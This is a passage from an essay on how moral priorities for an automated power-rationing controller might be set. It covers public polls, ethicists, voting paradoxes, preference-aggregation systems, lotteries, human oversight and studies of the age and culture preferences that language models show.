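The case for asking the public is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Everyone on the grid pays for it and might one day be in a building that loses power. Gabriel adds that majority voting allows more people to live under rules they have endorsed, and that giving each person one vote treats them as equals.

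But a majority may be prejudiced. In *Responsible Autonomy*, Dignum (2017) warns that what is socially accepted is not always morally acceptable, and compares polling the public to a Roman emperor following the crowd at the circus. Officials could exclude prejudiced people, but they would first have to decide who is prejudiced. Baum notes that ideas of madness and mental illness have changed greatly over time, so a test of moral fitness could easily exclude the wrong people.

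Officials could instead let everyone take part and restrict what the resulting rules may do. For example, they could ban ranking sites by ethnic group without judging any voter's character. Prejudice can also enter through a neutral-sounding rule, such as serving districts of long-standing residents first, so officials would need to compare how often each group loses power. Even then, they would catch only the prejudices they recognise. Gabriel warns against tying machines too closely to present morality, since earlier societies accepted serious injustices without recognising them.

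It is harder to say whether an age weight above one is itself a prejudice. In the Moral Machine, older and younger visitors both favoured the young, so the preference is not simply one group favouring itself. But people can be prejudiced against a group they belong to. A useful test is whether supporters can give a reason that applies to themselves at 85 and does not rest on a stereotype. The claim that old people do not mind the cold fails this test because it is a stereotype. The argument from years of life left can pass, although it remains open to the objections in the fourth section.

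Public opinion can also be manipulated. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) describes how someone could change a machine's values by changing the views it draws on. If officials announced that an online poll would set the age weight, a chain of care homes or a parents' association could flood it with responses.

Many of the people most affected cannot take part in a poll or election. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15, by Baum's figures. He thinks excluding children may not matter much if their parents are included, since parents invest heavily in their children's success. But parents are less able to represent a child in foster care or a teenager who disagrees with them.

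People with dementia, who make up a large share of care-home residents in many countries, often have weaker advocates. A grown daughter may live far away, and a care-home manager has a business to protect. In England, others can make many medical decisions for someone who lacks mental capacity, but the Mental Capacity Act 2005 forbids them to vote on that person's behalf. Residents who cannot decide for themselves can therefore have a proxy if setting the age weight is a medical decision, but not if it is settled by a vote. The United Nations committee on disability rights said in 2014 that when a person's wishes remain unclear after real efforts to find out, others should follow the best interpretation of that person's will and preferences rather than their own view of the person's best interests. For the grid, this could mean asking residents with mild dementia directly, helping them to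 answer, and asking relatives what the other residents used to say about such choices.

Most countries do not let foreign residents vote in national elections, although EU citizens living in another member state can vote in its local elections. A migrant family may have lived on the same feeder for ten years without any say in who controls it. Officials could recruit a citizens' panel by address instead of from the electoral register, but families who fear deportation may not answer the invitation. Longo cites work by Karusala and colleagues suggesting that marginalised groups may need intermediaries and collective support to contest such decisions.

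How long people stay can reasonably affect how much say they have in the rules, but not how much their lives count. A tourist who is in the hospital that evening has less claim to help write the rules, because she will live under them for only a few days, but she would lose as much by dying as any local patient.

### Ethicists and moral theories

Philosophers can show that two popular rules contradict each other, or that a rule has consequences its supporters never considered. A fixed theory is also harder to manipulate than a poll. Baum's criticism of following society's values makes a fixed theory more appealing, because designers who have to make moral choices anyway may as well make them openly.

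But philosophers also disagree, about age and numbers for example, so choosing an ethicist can amount to choosing an answer. Careful reasoning can also lead to conclusions that almost everyone rejects. Baum's example is David Benatar, whose arguments imply that people should stop having children and let humanity die out. Such a conclusion may be true, but that would not entitle anyone to impose it on people who have good-faith reasons to reject it.

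Consulting several theories does not solve this problem. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, distinguish moral aggregation from social aggregation. In moral aggregation, a designer who is unsure whether to save the most lives or the most life-years might give each theory some weight. The result would reflect the designer's doubts rather than the views of the people on the grid. Ethicists are more useful as critics of draft rules than as their sole authors, and Stanford's experience suggests that the rules still need testing even when ethicists are involved.

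### The people whose lives are at stake

The care-home residents and the children at the school have the most to lose, so they seem to have the strongest claim. If each of them voted to save their own site, the building with more people would always win. The controller also cannot hold a vote in the first seconds of a power failure.

People have a more plausible claim to control their own priority. An 88-year-old might say in advance that she would want the children kept warm first, much as some patients refuse resuscitation. Suppose a quarter of the residents signed such a statement and everyone in the homes faced the same risk. If the controller stopped counting those residents, its count of expected deaths at the care homes would fall from 1.2 to 0.9, and the break-even weight would fall from 3 to 2.25. A controller with an age weight of 2.5 would then heat the school, and residents who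 had not signed would lose their heating because of their neighbours' statements.

A hospital patient can give up a ventilator for someone else to use, but residents share a heating system, so none of them can give up only her own share. A resident may also sign a statement giving up her share without meaning it, because she thinks her family or the staff want her to. Operators could use such statements when power goes to individuals, for example when handing out home batteries, but should probably ignore them when choosing between buildings.

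### Human control at different speeds

Whoever sets the values, people also need to control how the machine applies them. Dignum distinguishes four ways of making decisions in an autonomous system. A person can be in control, the machine can reason morally for itself, or it can choose at random. Regulation can also build constraints into the surroundings so that the dilemma never arises, as when a smart road controls the cars. For the grid, that could mean a second feeder or a generator at the care homes. Dignum thinks random choice leaves nobody accountable or responsible. This seems too strong, because officials who install a lottery can still be held accountable for choosing it.

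When a large generator fails, the machine may have to cut load within milliseconds, before an engineer can read the alarm or approve the cut. In such cases, people can govern the machine only by setting the rules beforehand and reviewing the results afterwards.

Over four hours, they can do much more. Under the square rule in the second section, cutting power to the care homes for the first 15 minutes would cause 1.2 × (1/16)², or about 0.005, expected deaths. An engineer who reversed the cut at that point would avoid almost all the harm. The machine could make a provisional cut at once and let people decide what happens for the rest of the evening, provided that the first cut falls on sites where harm builds slowly, which rules out operating theatres.

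Good control requires more than the ability to intervene. Longo summarises two conditions for meaningful human control from work by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci. "Tracking" requires the system to respond to the facts and moral reasons that matter, which a fixed list fails to do when the school is full of children. "Tracing" requires at least one responsible person to understand what the system can do and what its effects may be. An official who signed off on the age weight without knowing that a value above 3 reversed the controller's choice would not meet that condition.

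Researchers have tested ways of dividing triage between people and machines. Work by Van den Bosch and colleagues favoured advice and delegation over triage by the machine alone. Van der Waa and colleagues ran an exploratory simulation, published in 2021 as *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, in which health professionals triaged patients with a computer agent under time pressure, with too few resources to follow every guideline. The researchers compared three ways of working together that gave the agent different amounts of autonomy.

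The professionals felt in control of the team's moral conduct when they quickly saw the consequences of decisions, but felt less control and less responsibility when the consequences came much later. They made little use of the agent's explanations during the task, though they later called them useful. The study measured people's experience in a simulation and did not test whether real patients did better. Still, it suggests a particular danger for power cuts, because a frail resident may die of pneumonia days after a cold evening. The engineer who approved the cut might never hear of the death unless someone is responsible for tracing such deaths and reporting them back.

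### Conditions for legitimate rationing

Norman Daniels, whose argument about prudent lifetime planning appeared earlier, worked with the psychiatrist James Sabin on what makes rationing legitimate when people cannot agree on principles. They first published their answer in 1997, in a paper about American health insurers, and called it "accountability for reasonableness". It sets four conditions:

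- *Publicity*: the decision-makers publish both the decision and the reasons for it.
- *Relevance*: the reasons are ones that fair-minded people, looking for terms they can all justify to one another, would accept as relevant.
- *Appeal*: people can challenge a decision, and the decision-makers revise it when new evidence or arguments justify doing so.
- *Enforcement*: a regulator or some other mechanism makes sure that the first three conditions hold.

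Stanford's vaccine plan did badly on the first three. The hospital had not explained the formula when NPR asked, and a missing location was no reason to make a doctor wait. Palo Alto Online reported that the vaccine task force allegedly left the list unchanged when residents contacted it.

A grid operator could publish the age weight, the estimates and the reasoning before winter. An appeal during a four-hour cut would come too late, so residents would have to challenge the rule in advance or ask for a review afterwards. A regulator could fine an operator that ignored the review's findings. Parents who know that the school will lose power first may stop using it as a shelter, but they could at least make other plans.

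The appeal condition does little for people who cannot prepare an appeal. In 2005 Jennifer Gibson and colleagues, who studied priority-setting in hospitals, proposed a fifth condition, empowerment, which requires institutions to reduce power differences between participants. For the grid, this might mean funding an independent advocate for care-home residents.

Relevance is the most disputed condition, because it depends on what counts as fair-minded. Many people accept life-years as a relevant reason, while others think any use of age insults old people. Daniels and Sabin do not claim that their conditions will produce agreement on the answer. Two cities could meet all four conditions and still heat different buildings, because one chose an age weight of 1 and the other chose 4.

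## Combining conflicting values in one rule set

Two cities can go on disagreeing about how much age should count if each has its own controller, but when two regions share one, somebody has to derive a single weight from their different answers. Averaging the answers and taking a vote both involve choices that can determine which building loses its heating, even though both methods seem neutral.

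### Averaging

Suppose a northern and a southern region have equal populations. The north gives a child's life 5 times the weight of a care-home resident's, and the south gives it twice the weight. The average is 3.5, above the break-even weight of 3, so the controller heats the school.

An official could just as well have asked how much a resident's life counts relative to a child's. The north would have said 0.2 and the south 0.5, expressing the same views as before. The average is 0.35, which makes a child's life worth about 2.86 times a resident's, so the controller heats the care homes. If another official asked each region to divide 100 points between the two lives, the result would be an exact tie.

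| What the official asks for | North | South | Average | Age weight | Site heated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child's life relative to a resident's | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 | School |
| Resident's life relative to a child's | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 2.86 | Care homes |
| 100 points split between child and resident | 83.3 and 16.7 | 66.7 and 33.3 | 75 and 25 | 3 | Tie |

The official could instead multiply the two weights and take the square root, which gives the geometric mean. This comes to 3.16 whichever life is the unit, so the school gets the power. But the method assumes that doubling a weight and halving it are equally large changes, and somebody has to defend that judgement. It also gives extreme views enormous influence. If one respondent out of a million gives old people no weight at all, the combined weight of an old person's life is zero.

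The median, or middle answer, avoids both problems when the number of answers is odd. It is also harder to manipulate. Suppose three districts favour age weights of 1, 2 and 5. The mean is 2.67, so the controller heats the care homes, but if the third district claims to favour 7, the mean rises to 3.33 and the controller heats the school instead. The median stays at 2. But the median does not reflect how strongly the losing side feels. If 51 per cent of people favour a weight of 2.9 and the rest favour 10, the controller heats the care homes every time.

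### Voting cycles and Arrow's theorem

Officials might prefer to let people vote on principles. Suppose three groups of equal size rank saving the most lives (L), saving the most life-years (Y) and holding a lottery (R).

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | L | Y | R |
| B | Y | R | L |
| C | R | L | Y |

Groups A and C prefer L to Y, A and B prefer Y to R, and B and C prefer R to L. Each principle therefore beats one rival two to one and loses to the other two to one. The majority's preferences form a cycle, even though each group's ranking is consistent.

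Whoever sets the order of the votes can then choose the winner. If L faces Y first, L wins and then loses to R. If Y faces R first, Y wins and then loses to L. If R faces L first, R wins and then loses to Y.

The Borda rule, a different voting method, does not solve this. Each voter gives an option one point for every option ranked below it, and the option with the most points wins. In the example above, all three principles tie. Even when the Borda rule produces a winner, the result can depend on whether an option with no chance of winning is on the ballot. Suppose three voters rank the principles L, Y, R and two rank them Y, R, L, where R is the lottery. Y wins with 7 points to 6 for L and 2 for R. If the officials remove R from the ballot, L wins by 3 points to 2, even though all five voters ranked R below Y and nobody changed their mind about L and Y.

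In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings escapes every problem of this kind. He considered methods that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking without cycles. He wanted such a method to satisfy three conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
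- No single person's ranking always prevails.

No method can satisfy all three conditions, so designers who replace majority voting with a more sophisticated method are choosing which one to give up. Under the Borda rule, which violates the second, an official can sometimes change the result by adding an option that has no chance of winning.

Arrow's theorem covers voting methods that must work for every possible set of rankings, so voting can still succeed if real opinions follow a simpler pattern. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting cannot cycle if the options lie along a line and each person prefers options closer to their own favourite. A vote on the age weight might fit this pattern, and the median favourite would then beat every other weight. The three principles do not fit it, because each is some group's last choice and none can be the compromise in the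 middle.

The theorem also concerns rankings, which don't show how strongly people prefer one option to another. Officials could ask people to rate the strength of their preferences, but they would then have to decide how to compare one person's ratings with another's, which leads back to the problem of averaging.

### Three systems that combined moral judgements

Between 2016 and 2020, researchers built several systems that turned people's moral judgements into rules for a machine. The largest, from Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues' *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), used about 18.25 million choices by 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website, or roughly 14 each. The researchers described each outcome by 23 numbers, such as how many girls or elderly men it would kill. They estimated the weight each visitor gave to each number, then averaged the weights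 across all visitors. In a new dilemma, a self-driving car would use these averages to score the possible outcomes and choose the highest.

The researchers averaged the models in advance because a car has no time to run 1.3 million of them separately. To see how much this changed the decisions, they compared the average model with a Borda vote by a sample of the individual models. Across 3,000 test dilemmas for each number of options, the two methods picked the same winner in 98.2 per cent of dilemmas with two options and 95.1 per cent of those with ten.

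These figures show that the average model is a good substitute for the individual models, but they do not show that those models represent the visitors. In a simulation with 20 invented voters, 30 answers from each identified the right winner only 84.3 per cent of the time, and real visitors gave about half as many answers each. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the error to cancel out across a large population.

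They also proved that, within their model, the same option wins under all the common voting rules. This avoids the voting cycle only by assumption, because the model represents the whole population by one average set of weights, with random variation around it. It would represent groups A, B and C as a single undecided voter.

*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) criticises using survey data to test whether a machine decides ethically, because this substitutes survey answers for moral facts. A machine could match the answers perfectly and reproduce all the respondents' prejudices.

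Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, found a different weakness. They studied a simplified population with a majority and a minority, each in complete agreement internally, and averaged the two groups' weights in the same way. Even when everyone is honest, the minority wins less than its share of the disputed cases, and it wins a smaller fraction of them as the groups disagree more often. In their model, a minority of 30 per cent wins about 26 per cent of disputed cases if the groups disagree about half of all cases, but only about 13 per cent if they disagree about five-sixths.

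The groups can also exaggerate. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can report weights that bring the average exactly to its own true view. Feffer and colleagues show that the groups do not always reach a point where neither can gain by changing its report, but when they do, the majority wins every dispute. Real groups are less united and less calculating than this, but a grid operator who announced the averaging formula in advance would still give organised groups a reason to overstate their views.

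A smaller project let people vote on decisions they knew well. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers deliver surplus food to organisations such as food pantries. Its donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each helped build a computer model of their own priorities. When a donation arrived, the models ranked the organisations that could receive it. The software combined these rankings using the Borda rule and showed the charity's staff its recommendations with explanations.

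Only a few dozen people voted. Noothigattu and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the food project, report that many of these voters compared up to 100 pairs of options, and that the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90 per cent accuracy. In a test on past donations, the algorithm distributed food more equally than the dispatchers had, without losing efficiency. The participants considered the algorithm fair, and building the models exposed inconsistencies in the managers' decisions.

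The method depends on people having the time and knowledge to answer dozens of questions, which many care-home residents would not have. Mistakes about food are also easier to correct, because a pantry that misses one delivery can come first for the next. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) names WeBuildAI's voting method as a possible way to govern AI systems assembled from many people's models, but does not implement it.

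The third system concerned kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, first asked 100 people which features of a patient should and should not affect priority. Eighty responses listed age as a feature that should count and ten as one that should not, although the instructions had mentioned age as an example. The researchers then described eight patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily before diagnosis, and were otherwise healthy or in remission from skin cancer. Another 289 people chose between the two patients in every possible pair.

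Respondents chose the healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank in 94 per cent of that patient's comparisons, and the 70-year-old who was otherwise the same in 56 per cent. The researchers gave each patient a score *p* such that the chance of people choosing patient *i* over patient *j* is:

pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

The younger of these two patients scored 1 and the older one 0.07. Like the Moral Machine's figure for age, this 14-to-1 ratio shows how reliably people choose the younger patient, not how much more they value that patient's life, so it isn't an age weight of 14. Noothigattu and colleagues made this criticism, and Freedman and colleagues also say that the scores need not be proportional to the importance of saving each patient.

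The scores only broke ties between plans that gave the same number of people a kidney. In 20 simulations of five years each, about 61.7 per cent of patients found a match with or without the scores. But the scores greatly affected which patients found one. With them, the top-ranked kind of patient found a match nearly twice as often as the lowest-ranked. The scores mainly affected patients who were hard to match because of their own or their donor's blood type.

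The researchers then replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones from 1 down to 0.993, keeping the patients in the same order. The results hardly changed, because when scores only break ties, the outcome depends mostly on the patients' order.

The size of the numbers could determine whether the grid controller heats the school or the care homes. If an engineer used the original scores as age weights, the weight would be about 14 and the controller would heat the school. With the evenly spaced scores, the weight would be 1.003 and it would heat the care homes. If the scores only broke ties, it would also heat the care homes, because that saves more lives. The same survey can therefore support either choice. Freedman and colleagues presented the work as a proof of concept and did not recommend using their weights for real patients.

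Das describes the food and kidney projects as promising ways to involve the public, but warns that learning from people's preferences could perpetuate injustice. He gives the example of Seattle's dialysis committee, whose members favoured people who shared their values.

### Judgements that change

All three systems depend on the assumption that people have settled priorities for a computer to discover. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues tested this assumption in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) by interviewing 20 members of the American public about who should receive a kidney. Four participants changed their opinions during the interview. Six were unsure of some of their decisions, and some said that more information about the patients might change their answers.

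Ten people used cut-offs or other rules that a simple weighted sum represents badly. Someone might, for example, put everyone under 18 first and ignore age among adults. A straight line fitted to her answers would imply a slight preference for a 40-year-old over a 60-year-old. If officials then averaged her line with other people's, the result would include a preference she does not hold.

Twenty interviews are too few to show how common any of these habits is in the population, but they help explain why other researchers got different answers when they presented people with the same dilemma at different times. But someone who changes her mind after hearing a good argument may have a better view than before, so a designer should perhaps give her later answer more weight instead of averaging the two.

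Judgements also depend on who already has the resource. *Explicit discrimination and ingroup favoritism, but no implicit biases* reports an experiment on hypothetical ventilator decisions during the pandemic. Participants were more likely to let an unfavoured patient keep a ventilator than to give an unused one to a patient they favoured. Similarly, the British respondents surveyed by Wilkinson and colleagues were somewhat less willing to withdraw a ventilator from a patient with poor prospects than to withhold it. On the grid, people who would put the school first might change their minds if the care homes already had power. An official could therefore influence the answer by asking whether to cut a site off instead of whether to leave it off.

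Many people in these interviews saw a use for AI in kidney allocation, but 17 of the 20 wanted caution and substantial human oversight. A designer could record indecision as a separate answer. If most people are unsure about a case, the controller could then rotate the cuts or ask an engineer. A survey that forced them to choose would instead give the controller an instruction that didn't reflect their doubt.

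### Choosing without knowing one's own place

Another approach tries to make people's judgements more impartial before combining them. Psychologists have turned Rawls's veil of ignorance into a survey question by asking people what they would choose if they did not know whom the decision would affect. *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports that, in seven experiments with over 6,000 participants, this question made people more likely to favour the greater good.

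During the pandemic, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, in *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, applied the method to the choice between giving a ventilator to an older or a younger patient. They asked participants which policy they would want if they did not know whether they were young or old. In two studies, of 414 and 1,276 people, this moved opinion towards saving the younger patient. The effect was largest among older participants, who opposed favouring the young when asked the ordinary question but supported it behind the veil.

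The British triage survey used a milder version. Respondents imagined that a relative would need a ventilator later in the year, without knowing whether the relative's chance of survival would be high or low. Ninety per cent chose the policy of treating the patient with the better chance.

The method deals with self-interest, which is a real problem when parents and care-home residents vote about their own buildings, but it still requires an age weight. Suppose someone behind the veil knows that her life depends on the last 2 MW. The care homes account for three-quarters of the expected deaths at the two sites, so she has a 75 per cent chance of being a resident and a 25 per cent chance of being a child. She should heat the school only if she thinks dying as a child would be more than three times as bad as dying as a resident. This is the same break-even weight as before, and she cannot use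 the veil to decide whether her own weight is above it.

The designer also decides what information people may use. In the experiments, participants ignored their age but knew how many patients there were and what was at stake for each. An older participant's opposition to favouring the young may be partly selfish, but it may also reflect knowledge of how much life is still worth at 75. Asking her to ignore her age treats both the selfishness and the knowledge as bias. A 30-year-old who imagines being 75 lacks this knowledge and may imagine it badly.

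### Common prohibitions with local weights

Regions that cannot agree on a weight could agree on limits for every controller and let each region decide the rest. For example, a national law might ban ranking sites by ethnic group, religion or income, and require every controller to keep the hospital's power on. Each region would choose its own age weight.

Suppose the north and the south each have their own 6 MW and a hospital, care homes and a school with the figures in the first section. If each cut lasts the whole evening, the machine heats the school in the north, where the weight is 5, and the care homes in the south, where the weight is 2. Neither region has to follow the other's priorities, and neither majority can deliberately put a minority district last.

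The arrangement avoids a national vote on age, but it makes people's heating depend on where they live. Northern care-home residents lose heating that southern residents with the same needs keep, while southern schoolchildren lose heating that northern ones keep. An official who counts only lives would find 0.8 avoidable expected deaths in the north, and one who counts only life-years would find 23.2 years needlessly lost in the south.

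Someone also has to decide which questions belong in the national law, and a ban that seems to concern something else can settle the dispute over age. If the regions rotate their cuts under the square rule, controllers using the north's weight would cut power to the care homes for 2.5 hours and to the school for 1.5, while those using the south's would cut the care homes for 1.6 hours and the school for 2.4. A law against leaving any site without power for more than 2.5 hours would allow both plans. If the limit were 2 hours, every controller would have to cut each building for exactly 2 hours, whatever its region's weight. An age weight of 3 would produce the same plan, so legislators might effectively choose that weight while thinking they were passing a safety rule.

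Under this arrangement, which sites get heat also depends on where the regional boundary is drawn. Suppose the government moves a small southern town with its own three sites into the north, and the town is too small to change the northern weight. Its controller now heats the school instead of the care homes. Expected deaths at the care homes rise from zero to 1.2 on each such evening, although the residents and buildings are the same. If a northern town moved south, expected deaths at its school would rise from zero to 0.4.

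People who stay in the same region can lose too. Suppose each region has three equal districts and uses the median of the weights its districts favour. Now suppose the government swaps the northern district that favours 7 with the southern district that favours 1.

| | Northern districts | Northern weight | Southern districts | Southern weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | 2, 5, 7 | 5 (school) | 1, 2, 2.5 | 2 (care homes) |
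| After the swap | 1, 2, 5 | 2 (care homes) | 2, 2.5, 7 | 2.5 (care homes) |

After the swap, both regions heat the care homes. In the three districts that were originally in the north, schoolchildren lose their heating and care-home residents gain it, although no district has changed its opinion. A party that wanted more protection for the old could get it nationwide by redrawing one boundary, and a party with the opposite aim could look for a boundary that did the reverse. Officials could reduce this risk by having an independent commission draw the boundaries, or by letting a district keep its previous weight until the next public review.

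### Lotteries and rotation

If nobody can justify putting one group first, officials can decide by lottery. *Ethical heuristics for pandemic allocation of ventilators across hospitals* discusses distributing ventilators at random among hospitals that have run out of capacity. An open draw gives each hospital the same chance and makes it difficult for politicians to send supplies to their own voters.

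But giving each hospital an equal chance does not give each patient an equal chance. If one hospital has 10 people waiting for a ventilator and another has 100, a patient at the first is ten times as likely to get the next one as a patient at the second. A draw between the care homes and the school could also give equal chances to each side or to each person. The homes would have a 50 per cent chance under the first rule and could have more under the second. Somebody also has to decide who enters the draw. Leaving the hospital out protects its patients, as most people would want, but it is a judgement that their claim is too strong to leave to luck.

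A lottery can also choose between views instead of sites. For each shortage, the controller could draw one person's age weight at random and follow it. Economists call this random dictatorship. Nobody gains by lying about their age weight, and a group with 30 per cent of the population wins 30 per cent of its disputes on average, so the method avoids both faults that Feffer and colleagues found in averaging. With the northern and southern weights, each building would get the power on about half the evenings, and expected deaths would average 0.8. But the controller would sometimes draw an extreme view, such as that old people's lives count for nothing, so officials would need to limit which weights could enter the draw.

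Rotation depends less on luck because both sites get power for part of the evening. It appears to treat them equally, but people can mean different things by an equal share.

| Aim of the rotation | Care homes off | School off | Deaths at care homes | Deaths at school | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal hours without power | 2 h | 2 h | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Equal expected deaths | 1 h 28 min | 2 h 32 min | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
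| Fewest expected deaths | 1 h | 3 h | 0.075 | 0.225 | 0.30 |

These figures use the square rule. An operator who promised only to "take turns" would probably choose equal hours, because that plan is the simplest to explain, and accept 0.1 more expected deaths than necessary.

### Uncertainty between moral theories

A single official may also be unsure which moral theory is right. For example, an official might think there is a 60 per cent chance that the controller should save the most lives and a 40 per cent chance that it should save the most life-years. *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), by the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, examines how someone in that position should act.

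If she follows the theory she thinks most likely and heats the care homes, she disregards how much is at stake under each theory. A cautious person might avoid a choice that is slightly wrong under one theory and catastrophic under the other, even if the second theory is less likely. She could therefore multiply the stakes under each theory by its probability, much as an engineer multiplies the harm of an accident by its chance of happening.

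The difficulty is that the theories count different things. Heating the care homes saves 0.8 more lives than heating the school, while heating the school saves 23.2 more life-years. To compare them, the official needs an exchange rate *k*, the number of life-years under the second theory that matter as much as one life under the first. The care homes win if:

0.6 × 0.8 × *k* > 0.4 × 23.2

This holds when *k* is above about 19.3. She should heat the school if the rate is 10 and the care homes if it is 40. Neither theory specifies the rate, so her 60 and 40 per cent are not enough to decide which to heat.

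She might try to avoid choosing a rate by scoring plans on the same scale under both theories, with the best available plan at 1 and the worst at 0. If she compares only the two plans for the last 2 MW, they are a full point apart under each theory, and the care homes win by 0.6 to 0.4. If she also lists the plan that cuts off the hospital, which is the worst under both theories, the gap between the other two shrinks to about 0.31 for lives and 0.58 for life-years. Weighted by the theories' probabilities, the school now wins by 0.23 to 0.18. Adding a plan she would never choose has reversed her decision, as adding the lottery to the ballot did under the Borda rule. She could list only serious plans, but she would have to decide which ones count as serious before knowing which building that would favour.

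## The preferences AI models already show

In all the methods in the previous section, people set out to produce a rule set. A utility could instead give a large language model the figures for the shortage and ask it which site to cut. Such a model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word. It would produce an answer even if nobody had ever chosen an age weight.

Researchers have begun to study AI models' preferences, mostly by asking the models about invented car crashes, kidney patients and robots. None of the studies below observed a model allocating real power, organs or hospital beds, and a working controller would receive different information from that in the test questions. The tests can reveal a model's default preferences, meaning the priorities it shows when nobody has told it which to apply.

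### Where default preferences come from

Training usually has two stages. In the first, a computer adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts the next word well in books, websites and other text. If writers describe a child's death as a tragedy more often than an old man's, the model can pick up that pattern. In the second stage, the developer trains the model to give answers that human raters prefer. Raters who mark down anything that looks discriminatory may push the model towards treating patients equally, even if none of them had triage in mind.

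Models rarely copy their answers about who should come first word for word from their training text. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, tested 13 models on moral questions in six languages. They traced more than 26,000 responses back to training text and found only about 3 per cent verbatim overlap, so an engineer could rarely find the source of a preference by searching the training text for the response's wording.

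Changing the language did not reliably make models reflect its speakers' values. When Farid and colleagues analysed one model's explanations, they found that it reasoned most often about overall consequences in five of the six languages. The exception was Hindi, in which it appealed more to duty. The exact shares are uncertain because another language model sorted the explanations and a human expert checked only 40 of them.

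### How researchers measure them

Most studies use forced choices. The question ends by asking for A or B, and the model computes a score for each letter. The gap between the scores, δ, sets the probability that it picks B:

P(B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−δ/T))

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. With T at 1, B has a 50 per cent chance when the gap is 0 and an 88 per cent chance when it is 2. Researchers either read the scores directly or ask the same question many times and count the answers. They then vary one feature, such as age, and measure how far the choices move, which, as in the human surveys, is not an age weight.

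The word "preferences" may also suggest more order than these patterns have. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, such as damaging an ally's equipment or physically harming someone. If a model's answers form a cycle, like the votes in the previous section, no ranking can describe them.

Each model faced 12 sets of choices, 60 in total across the models. A single ranking fitted 36 of the 60 sets if the model had to favour the higher-ranked option more than half the time, but only 8 if it had to do so at least 90% of the time. Swapping which violation came first changed the ranking, or the way it failed, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

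When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent ranking. For three of them, that ranking matched none of the individual sets. The researchers read the probabilities before the models could work through the question in writing, and doing so might have made the answers steadier. But a published average can hide the fact that a model's choice depends on which site the operator lists first.

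### Larger models and the average person

For their MultiTP test, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave 19 models Moral Machine dilemmas in 107 languages and compared the answers with the preferences measured in each country. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports that agreement was weak for most of the models.

A later study, *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026), found a more encouraging trend across 75 model configurations with between 0.27 billion and 1,000 billion parameters. Most faced 10,000 crash dilemmas, but the slower ones, which write out their reasoning first, faced 5,000. Takemoto measured each configuration on the Moral Machine's nine preferences and calculated how far its results were from the average of all the site's human visitors.

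Larger models were closer to that average. The distance shrank by roughly 21 per cent with each tenfold increase in size (a power law with an exponent of −0.10), so halving it would take a model about a thousand times as large. Size explained only half of the variation in distance, and Takemoto had to rely on outside estimates of the size of commercial models. Models that reasoned in writing were also closer, especially among small models.

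That average is a questionable target for a grid controller because of who the visitors were and because the crash victims they chose between all faced the same danger.

### Few differences between countries

*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (Ng and Kasneci, 2026) tested whether models adjust to the country they serve. In each of its nine scenarios, a robot can help only one person or group first. In one, a child and a grandparent are both in distress. In another, a college laboratory has one respirator for a younger and an older student. Four models answered in English for the United States, Chinese for China, Japanese for Japan and Spanish for Mexico. With four prompt styles and 100 repetitions of each combination, the models made 57,600 choices.

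The Moral Machine supplied the expected order of the countries. American visitors, for instance, favoured the larger group more strongly than Japanese visitors did, so a model that tracked the difference would help the larger group more often in the American version. Ng and Kasneci made 864 such comparisons between pairs of countries and calculated:

rank agreement = (pairs in the expected order − pairs in the reverse order) / all pairs

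A model with perfect tracking would score 1, and one that treated every country identically would score 0. The overall score was 0.086, which means that only about 74 more pairs were in the expected order than in the reverse order. The models differed most on age.

| Model | Rank agreement, all scenarios | Share of age results that followed the expected order |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.315 | 85.4% |
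| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 0.069 | 27.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 27.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | −0.051 | 37.5% |

The answers on age also changed with the setting. When asked in Chinese, the models strongly favoured the child over the grandparent in most tests, but usually favoured the older person when a robot had one appointment left to give to a welfare applicant. The older applicant had chronic health needs and the younger one was out of work, so the models may have responded to need as much as to age.

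Ng and Kasneci assume that the order of countries found in fatal crashes also holds for everyday help, but nobody has tested this. The four models are also older than those now sold, and newer ones may behave differently.

Takemoto's result and this one can both be true because they measure different things. The Moral Machine's country averages on age are fairly close together, so a model that gave the overall average for every country would never be far from any country's own average. Its rank agreement would still be zero, because it would give the same answer for Japan and Mexico. Ng and Kasneci similarly write that "culture-blind does not mean culture-wrong".

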